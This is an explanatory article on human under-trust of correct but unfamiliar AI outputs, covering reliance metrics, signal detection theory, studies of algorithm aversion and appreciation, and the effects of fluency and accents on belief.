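# Under-trust of correct AI outputs that look unfamiliar

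## What under-trust is and how it is measured

A person under-trusts an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output when they reject or discount it more than the evidence available to them warrants. Over-trust is the opposite error. It includes automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and the person could have noticed. People can under-trust any output, but they seem especially likely to under-trust unfamiliar ones, whose wording, method or conclusion is rare in what they have seen before.

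A well-known example comes from a March 2016 match in Seoul between Google's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players. AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board. *How Google's AI Viewed the Move No Human Could Understand* (2016) reports that one commentator, a very strong player, called it "a very strange move" and another took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one (*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016), but winning a game does not show that any single move in it was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives better evidence from KataGo, another Go program, which would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move. The commentators' doubt did no harm because they were not deciding whether to play the move, but an amateur taking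 advice from AlphaGo who reacted as they did would have rejected a good move.

### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

The distinction between the two errors is older than modern AI. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused their navigation system by relying on it after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

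Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of fires and also goes off on 1% of days without a fire. If a fire breaks out on one day in a thousand, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. A worker who stops running for the door is neglecting the device, but has correctly learned that most of its alarms are false. So disuse is under-trust only when the evidence supports relying on the device more.

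Despite its name, under-trust is a behaviour, not a feeling. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. Under-trust is therefore better measured by recording people's decisions than by asking them how much they trust the system.

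Appropriate reliance is the target between the two errors. One common definition, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) repeats and criticises, is agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. Taken literally, this requires perfect knowledge. A careful judge with little evidence will sometimes reject a correct answer without being at fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard, which compares people's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining the human's own prediction with the AI's recommendation. By this standard, reliance is appropriate when people use the available information well, and under-trust means falling short of the benchmark by rejecting the AI's recommendations too often. One rejected correct answer is not enough to establish under-trust, though a pattern of them might be.

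### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

The rate at which a judge accepts unfamiliar answers means something only after someone has sorted the decisions by whether the output was correct. If half of the answers are wrong, for example, a perfect judge would accept only half. The two possible errors are a false rejection, where the judge marks a correct output wrong or declines to use it, and a false acceptance, where the judge marks a wrong output correct or uses it. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched after seeing its advice, but neither rate separates good decisions from bad ones.

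Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, added a further refinement. If a person accepts correct advice, the advice may have changed nothing, because the person may have held the same view already. They therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict. This gives two measures:

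- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

They tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Among those who saw the advice without any explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means that people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two and mostly kept their own answers. These rates don't support Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that participants were good at spotting wrong advice. Schemmer and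 colleagues also saw a large share of under-reliance, but keeping their own answers was not clearly a mistake for participants. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the experimenters had picked the reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them, and participants on their own were right about 55% of the time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones from the judge's willingness to accept answers in general. In this model, every answer gives the judge an impression of how sound it is. Correct answers seem sounder on average, but the impressions from correct and incorrect answers form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the cutoff above which the judge accepts an answer,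 so a higher c means the judge demands more evidence.

Let H be the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. The false rejection rate is then 1 − H and the false acceptance rate is F. The formulas, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply them to AI advice, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell correct from wrong. The judge leans towards accepting if c is negative and towards rejecting if it is positive. In the hotel experiment, the group without explanations had a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about 0.56.

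Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement and was correct, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which indicates weak discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, and a c of about 0.63, which indicates a strong lean towards rejecting advice. In these disagreements, people would have been right about 62% of the time if they had always switched to the AI's answer, but they were right only roughly 52% of the time. The datasets do not sort advice by how odd it looked, so they cannot show that oddness caused people to reject it.

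Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) take over- and under-reliance as signs that people cannot distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. But people with decent sensitivity to that difference can also reject a lot of correct advice if they require too much evidence before accepting it, and that problem needs a different remedy.

The same confusion can make an intervention look more effective than it is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, so people may simply have accepted advice more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) provides a clearer example. Compared with explanations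 that only highlighted features of the case, explanations that included examples led people to accept more of the correct advice and reject less of the wrong advice. This looks much more like a lower criterion for accepting advice than better judgement.

### A worked example

In an invented case where looking unfamiliar does affect acceptance, a judge sees 1,000 answers from an AI system, of which 800 look familiar and 200 do not. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones among those that look familiar, but 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones among those that look unfamiliar.

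| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 650 | 150 |
| Correct, accepted | 585 | 90 |
| Correct, rejected (false rejections) | 65 | 60 |
| Wrong, accepted (false acceptances) | 75 | 10 |
| Wrong, rejected | 75 | 40 |
| Share of answers accepted | 82.5% | 50% |
| Share of decisions that are right | 82.5% | 65% |
| Share right if the judge accepted everything | 81.25% | 75% |
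| d′ | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.29 |

For familiar answers, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. For unfamiliar ones, it is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10, so the judge is almost as good at telling right from wrong among unfamiliar answers as among familiar ones. But the criterion rises by 0.93, from a lean towards accepting to a lean towards rejecting. As a result, the judge wrongly rejects 60 of the 150 correct unfamiliar answers, compared with 65 of the 650 correct familiar ones. The judge is right on 65% of the unfamiliar answers, whereas accepting them all would be right 75% of the time.

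Nearly all of that loss comes from the criterion. If the judge kept the weaker sensitivity of 1.10 but applied the criterion used for familiar answers, −0.64, about 78% of the decisions on unfamiliar answers would be right. Raising sensitivity to 1.28 while keeping the strict criterion would bring the figure only to about 68%.

So far the sums treat both errors as equally bad, and often they are not. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best criterion depends on sensitivity, on how common correct cases are and on what each outcome is worth. In the terms used above, with k for the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false rejection:

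best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln [(share wrong ÷ share correct) × k]

With equal costs (k = 1), the best cutoff for the unfamiliar answers is about −1.0, far below the judge's +0.29, and it would make about 79% of decisions right. Accepting everything beats the judge as long as k stays below 1.5. Above that, the judge does better, so the example doesn't support accepting every unfamiliar answer when a mistake could kill someone. The formula can also give the k at which a cutoff would be ideal, which is about 1.9 for the judge's cutoff on familiar answers and about 4.1 for the cutoff on unfamiliar ones. Unless mistakes in unfamiliar answers do about twice as much damage as mistakes in familiar ones, the judge is acting as though only 58% of the unfamiliar answers were correct when 75% are, and the gap between those percentages measures the under-trust.

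### When the judge's decisions train the system

The judge can also be a rater who helps train the AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI systems that produce text, raters compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer by giving those outputs higher scores. They then use the scores as rewards to train the system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. If a rater marks down a correct answer because it looks strange, that false rejection becomes part of the reward model's training data.

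### Four causes that look alike

Suppose an engineer rejects a correct recommendation from an AI system to use a thinner beam in a footbridge. She may object to taking structural advice from software. The text may have put her off because it uses odd terms and presents its points in an order no engineer would use. The conclusion may clash with what she expects of footbridges. Or she may object to none of these but lack the means to redo the calculation. A record of her decisions would show only that she rejected a correct output, whichever reason she had. The four reasons call for different remedies, and an experiment that changes two of them at once cannot show which change had the effect.

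| Suspected cause | What the study must vary | What it must hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Whether the advice carries the name of a machine or a person | The advice itself, word for word, and what judges know of the adviser's record |
| The wording | Phrasing, layout, tone | The claim, the reasoning behind it, the source |
| The content | How expected the conclusion or the method is | Source, style, ease of checking, share of correct items |
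| Inability to check | The judge's time, training or tools for checking | The output and its source |

Each condition needs both correct and wrong outputs, in the same known proportions, whatever the study varies. Otherwise researchers cannot compute d′ or c, and they will mistake a sensible reaction to worse answers for prejudice.

The source of the advice is the easiest to isolate, because experimenters can simply change the label. In one of the skin-cancer datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the original experimenters told some dermatologists that their advice came from an AI and others that it came from a group of peers. If the advice is the same, a gap between such groups would point to algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm's is as good or better.

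Wording is harder to isolate because rewriting an output can easily change its meaning. A study needs independent readers to confirm that the plain and odd versions make the same claim with equal confidence. Any remaining difference in trust can then count as an effect of wording, perhaps through processing fluency, which is how easily a text reads.

An experimenter cannot make the content of a claim more surprising without changing the claim. The best available design compares many expected and unexpected items, matched on accuracy and on how hard they are to verify. The experimenter also has to measure what each judge expects rather than guess it, for instance by recording the judge's predictions before showing any advice.

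Being unable to check answers should reduce a judge's sensitivity, whereas prejudice against machines, odd phrasing or surprising claims can move the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged, as in the worked example. If a low d′ recovers once the judge has a calculator, an hour or a proof-checking program, that is good evidence that the judge was unable to check. The closely related idea of legibility is how well a given judge can tell whether reasoning is correct by reading it. Being unable to check may also move the criterion, and for good reason. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, the best policy for performance is to always follow the system when it is better than the human on average, and never when it is worse. A judge in that position who rejects everything may be mistaken about the system's record rather than about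 any one answer.

People may be less likely to reject correct AI answers when they can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then settled on a final answer. When a team was wrong at first and a correct answer was available from an AI teammate, the team failed to adopt it only 3.9% of the time. The comparable figure in the hotel experiment was about 70%. A seasoned trivia player can often recognise a right answer on sight, while someone reading a hotel review has almost nothing to check it against. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including expertise and motivation, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Teams in the tournament gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one on 1.7% of the questions where they were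 right at first and at least one AI was wrong. Because this percentage and the 3.9% have different bases, they do not show by themselves which error happened more often.

Move 37 would be a good test item because a Go move has no wording that could affect how players judge it. An experimenter could show the position to strong players, tell half of them that a human professional had chosen the move, and give some players in each group time with a Go program before asking for a verdict. The same players would also have to judge ordinary moves of equal quality and strange moves that were mistakes, so that the experimenter could find the effect of the move's rarity.

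## Distrust of a machine as the source

Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgement even when an algorithm's is at least as good. In research on it, "algorithm" covers anything from a simple formula to a modern AI system. The idea goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert studies a case and forms a view, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that Meehl reviewed 20 studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and that the formulas did better than the people. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

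*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the belief that people distrust algorithms to Meehl's account of experts' scepticism. Other researchers told similar stories, and decades passed before anyone tested the belief. The experts' scepticism is weak evidence that people dislike machines, because Meehl was telling them that a formula did their job better than they did. They might have been just as sceptical of a rival clinician who told them they were worse at their job.

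### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

The experimenters divided people at random into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students, next to the true results. Another made its own 15 predictions and saw how they turned out. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

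Betting on the model's predictions would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. The result was similar when people chose between the model and a stranger. It also appeared in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

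Some of the lost confidence was justified. A bonus of $1.78 for ten predictions means the model came within five percentiles only about 18% of the time. The control group estimated 47% on average, and the group that had seen only the model's results estimated 28%, which was still too high but much closer. This second group had learned nothing about its own skill, so its move away from the model is not clearly under-trust.

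The people who saw both the model's and the human's results are a better test. Across the five experiments, 83% of them saw the model do better than the human, yet many of these people still bet against it, which is under-trust. In the four experiments that allowed a comparison, they were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four the difference could have been chance.

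People may distrust a model because they hope for a perfect prediction and think only a human can make one. Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for this explanation. In their largest experiment, among people who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, 55% of those who had seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

People's confidence in themselves mattered too. In one experiment that varied the bonus rule, people were least willing to use the model when a prediction within 20 percentiles earned the bonus. This easier target raised their confidence in their own predictions but hardly changed their confidence in the model's.

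### The same advice under two labels

Other researchers often cite these experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues object that people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. They also point out that a choice between an algorithm and oneself cannot separate distrust of algorithms from too much trust in oneself. To address this, they gave everyone identical advice and changed only the name of the adviser.

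In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates. Everyone then guessed again. The experimenters measured how far each person moved:

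weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. The average weight was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from people. If someone first guessed 143 pounds and the advice was 163, a weight of 0.45 would move their guess to 152, and a weight of 0.30 would move it to 149.

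Logg and colleagues call this preference for the algorithm "algorithm appreciation". They found it again when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 researchers who predicted the result of the attraction experiment wrongly expected, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

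Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, without showing anyone the model's record, to test how people's choices change when the alternative to the algorithm is their own judgement. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people based their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. So at least part of what looks like distrust of a machine is people's ordinary habit of giving too little weight to advice that differs from their own view.

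Expertise seems to make people discount advice more. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. An engineer who rejects an AI system's design might therefore have rejected a colleague's design too.

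People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still under-trust it. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. The best policy is to move about halfway towards a single stranger's guess (a weight of 0.5), since the stranger is probably as good a guesser as oneself, and almost all the way towards the average of 314 guesses (a weight of nearly 1). Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the stranger, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but fell further short of the ideal weight for the algorithm, by 0.66 compared with 0.26.

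Even changing only the adviser's label does not isolate a feeling about machines. People may reasonably expect "an algorithm" to be more accurate than "another participant", because the first label suggests a calculation and the second a guess. Logg and colleagues did not give both advisers the same known track record, so their results cannot separate this expectation from a feeling about machines.

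### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 pool the results of many earlier experiments. Both express the difference between people's responses to AI and to humans as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative d here means people favoured the human.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). At that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56% of the time. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to strong appreciation (0.78).

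They argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from the way researchers study it. People responded most negatively to robots, and more negatively in transport and public safety than in business. Responses have grown less negative over time, especially in judgments of an AI's competence, where the most recent studies show almost no aversion. Aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies.

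Strictly, algorithm aversion requires an algorithm at least as good as the human, so the average does not measure it. For 275 of the 440 effects, the data do not record how the AI's performance compared with the human's. The average was −0.23 where the two performed equally and −0.11, which is not clearly different from zero, where the AI was better. Whether the human was an expert mattered more. People favoured human experts over AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01). This helps explain why Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly ordinary participants, found so little aversion.

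*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pools 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personalized treatment. MIT Sloan, one author's business school, gives predicting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of tasks that meet both conditions. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

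The theory predicts resistance to a capable AI in personal matters. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the co-author Jackson Lu explains that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from others, and feel that AI cannot do this however much data it has. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the averages for all four combinations, with tasks divided at the median on each scale:

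| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred humans most strongly for impersonal tasks at which AI seemed less capable. That preference may be reasonable, because turning down a worse adviser is not under-trust. The −0.36 result is the clearest candidate for under-trust, since people preferred humans even though AI seemed capable, but some of them may have had good reasons to want personal treatment.

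These capability ratings came from coders the researchers recruited, not from the participants in each study. They may also be out of date, because the supplement lists no article later than 2022. The results therefore mostly describe reactions to statistical models, robots and imagined systems, not to the chatbots that millions of people began using after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela found the reverse. Only 13 of the 440 effects in the second meta-analysis involved AI labeled as a robot, so neither result is reliable evidence of how people treat robots.

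An average near zero can also hide two opposed groups. *In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. After receiving information about the algorithm, many of those who had preferred a human switched to the algorithm, but many others did not. A developer who knew only the average might conclude that the source makes no difference, even though it matters a great deal to many users.

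### Rating advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates experiments in which people rate advice from those in which they say whether they would follow it. Bystanders, who only evaluated the advice, showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while decision-makers, who had to accept or decline a recommendation, generally preferred human advice. For instance, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but rated AI-generated plans as highly as human ones when they did not have to act on them.

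The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, such as when it had little personal relevance. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues report that people showed more appreciation of AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour. A survey in which people praise an AI system's advice may therefore overestimate how many of them will take it. Aversion to the source may also affect the ratings of people who help train AI systems less than it affects a patient's decision, because raters do not have to act on the answers they judge.

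The difference between bystanders and decision-makers does not fully explain why the two best-known sets of experiments had different results. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* repeats a related suggestion that Logg and colleagues studied decisions for other people, while research that found aversion to algorithms studied decisions for oneself. But participants in both sets of experiments made predictions about strangers, songs or airports, and many could win money for accuracy. Better explanations are whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and whether they had to give up their own judgement to use it.

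### Remedies

If people reject algorithms partly because they don't want to surrender their own judgement, letting them keep some control should help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in three studies that paid people for accurate forecasts. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their changes may make a good forecast worse, but a tight limit on the size of the changes limits the damage. This remedy suits numbers better than some other kinds of output, because changing a forecast from 70 to 68 makes little difference, whereas a small change to one line of a proof can make the proof invalid.

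Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of remedies for this distrust. The average effect was small, at 0.23 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms.

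Both suggestions would make people more willing to accept advice, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This is useful if the algorithm is better than its users and they reject its advice too often. If the algorithm is poor, users would reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones.

### When the advice is an accusation

People's willingness to follow a machine can also depend on its verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and surgery were truthful. A slider next to each account showed an AI lie detector's verdict, from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants gave their own verdict on a second slider. The detector was fictitious, and the experimenters made its verdicts correct 89% of the time for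 one group and 54% for the other.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated accounts 19 points more truthful than the AI did when it had labeled them lies, but only 5 points less truthful than the AI did when it had labeled them truthful. The gap grew with the AI's confidence, especially for accounts it had labeled lies.

Because of this reluctance, people with the good detector judged less accurately than the detector alone. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true account received a more truthful score than a randomly chosen lie. The rate was 90% for the good detector alone but 76% for the people who used it. With the poor detector, it was 54% for the AI alone and 57% for people, a difference that could be chance.

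Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overrate their ability to spot lies. Even those with the good detector rated their own performance about the same as the AI's, and people who rated themselves more highly deviated more from its judgments. The second is that people assume others are honest until they have a strong reason for suspicion, and know that a false accusation does harm.

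The finding about confidence is less secure than the title suggests, because the scale could produce much of it. Suppose a participant ignores the AI and always puts the slider at 60 out of 100, slightly on the truthful side. The gap between participant and AI is 15 points when the AI makes a hesitant accusation of 45 and 55 points when it makes a confident accusation of 5, even though the participant has not reacted to the AI's confidence. Real participants did not ignore the AI, since those with the better detector did much better, but anyone who only partly follows advice will also end up further from extreme advice. The drop from 90% to 76% does not have this problem, and is better evidence that people rejected advice they should have taken.

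The experiment cannot show that people were reacting to a machine, either. Every verdict carried the same AI label, and no group received the same accusations from a human expert. Someone who hesitates to call a stranger a liar on an AI's word might hesitate just as much on a detective's. The participants also earned nothing extra for accuracy, and the people they judged faced no consequences.

### Distrust of the source or dislike of the style

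Most of these experiments have little bearing on unfamiliar wording because the advice in them had almost no wording. It was a percentile, a weight in pounds or a position on a slider. The experiments also differ in what they changed from one group to another:

| Experiments | What differed between groups or items | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, weight, songs and attraction | The label on identical advice | An effect of the source, including beliefs about its ability |
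| Dietvorst and colleagues | Whether people had seen the human's and the model's results, which also differed in accuracy | An effect of experience with each forecaster |
| Loconte and colleagues | The AI's verdict, confidence and overall accuracy | An effect of the content of AI advice, with no human adviser for comparison |

An older experiment comes closer to testing reactions to written reasoning. Logg and colleagues report that Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave people arguments about logic problems and attributed the same argument to either a human or an "expert system", an early kind of AI program. People agreed more with the argument when it was attributed to the machine. In a follow-up by Dijkstra, people kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes. Because the wording was identical, style could not have caused the difference, but the experiment also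 cannot show how people would have reacted to an argument in an unfamiliar style.

Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the effect of its author label by comparing real human and AI texts with and without labels. In an invented example, readers rate two equally correct answers out of 10. Readers who do not know who wrote the answers give the human's 7.0 and the AI's 6.2, while readers who see the true author's name on each give them 7.1 and 5.7. The 0.8 gap between the unlabelled answers comes from something in the texts, such as their wording or choice of argument. The labels widen the gap to 1.4, so they account for the other 0.6. If the experimenters had used only labelled answers, they might have blamed the whole gap on prejudice against machines.

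Readers may still suspect that a machine wrote an answer after the label is removed, because many people think they can recognise AI writing. An odd phrase might lower a rating because the reader dislikes the phrase, or because it makes the reader suspect a machine. Asking readers to guess the author helps only a little, since some may guess "AI" because they disliked the text. A better test would be to tell another group that a person wrote both answers, check that they believe it, and explain the deception afterwards. If the AI's answer still scored lower in that group, distrust of machines could not be the reason.

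## Distrust of unfamiliar wording and presentation

Readers may distrust an answer because of its wording, even when they do not care who or what wrote it. The main psychological explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to take in. People treat that ease as a cue to truth, so a correct answer in unfamiliar terms could seem less likely to be true than the same answer in familiar prose.

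### How ease becomes belief

Suppose someone who has never heard of Osorno reads "Osorno is in Chile" in pale yellow letters on a white screen. The poor contrast slows them down, and they feel a slight effort without noticing its cause. They take that effort as a sign that the claim is a little less likely to be true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* attributes this to people being more sensitive to their feelings than to the source of those feelings. Fonts, handwriting, unclear recordings and unfamiliar accents can also cause such effort, according to Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) in *Metacognitive experiences as information*.

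Ease of reading can also be real evidence that a claim is true, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) argue that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth. People repeat true statements more often than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to process. Experimenters have reversed this association by training people on statements where the easy ones were false. Ease misleads people when it comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letters.

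### Print and repetition

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read on a white screen, such as blue and red, and others in harder-to-read colours, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than chance, and the harder-to-read ones about as often as chance. The difference between the two was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. The effect seems to come from clear print making students a little too willing to believe, rather than from unclear print making them disbelieve.

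Later researchers have had trouble repeating even this small effect. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments that varied colour contrast. They also tested a 2008 study's idea that print affects belief most when it suddenly changes from hard to easy to read. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the contrast nor the sudden change affected their judgements of truth. Aktepe and Heck then pooled their results with published studies and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

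Repetition has a larger and more reliable effect. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later judge a mix of those statements and new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as more true. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The correction was needed because an earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies, which suggests that many null results went unpublished.

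The effect appears even when people have relevant knowledge or earn money for accuracy. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence that it can last for a month. They also cite studies that found the effect for extremely implausible statements, though Ye and colleagues say it does not appear consistently for such statements.

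The repetition experiments come closest to testing unfamiliarity itself, but they do not isolate wording, because repeating a statement makes both its words and its claim familiar. Researchers also disagree about why repetition makes statements more believable. Fluency is the dominant explanation, but the newer referential theory holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. If so, a correct answer might seem doubtful because its ideas are new to the reader, even if it reads smoothly.

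If unfamiliar wording made correct answers seem less sound by 0.37 standard deviations, a judge who accepted 80% of correct answers in familiar wording would accept about 68% of them in unfamiliar wording. The real loss is probably smaller, because the 0.37 also includes the effect of the claim itself being familiar.

### Foreign accents

Accents are a useful comparison for odd wording because they change how a statement sounds without changing its meaning. In Lev-Ari and Keysar's first experiment, 30 native speakers of American English listened to 45 trivia statements, such as the claim that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can. Native speakers read a third of the statements aloud, people with a mild foreign accent read another third, and people with a heavy foreign accent read the rest.

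To keep listeners from assuming that foreigners knew less about the subject, the experimenter first had each listener record some statements for supposed future participants, so that they understood that the speakers were only reading aloud what she had given them. The listeners then marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was at 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones, so an accent lowered the average mark by about 5% of the line's length.

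In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 new listeners that the study was testing whether speech that is hard to understand is harder to believe. These listeners rated mildly accented statements about as true as native ones (7.52 and 7.47 cm), but still rated heavily accented ones lower (6.90 cm). Knowing about the bias may help people correct for a slight difficulty but not a large one.

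Half of the statements were false, and the published averages combine true and false statements. The results suggest that an accent makes people less willing to believe statements, but they cannot show whether it also makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

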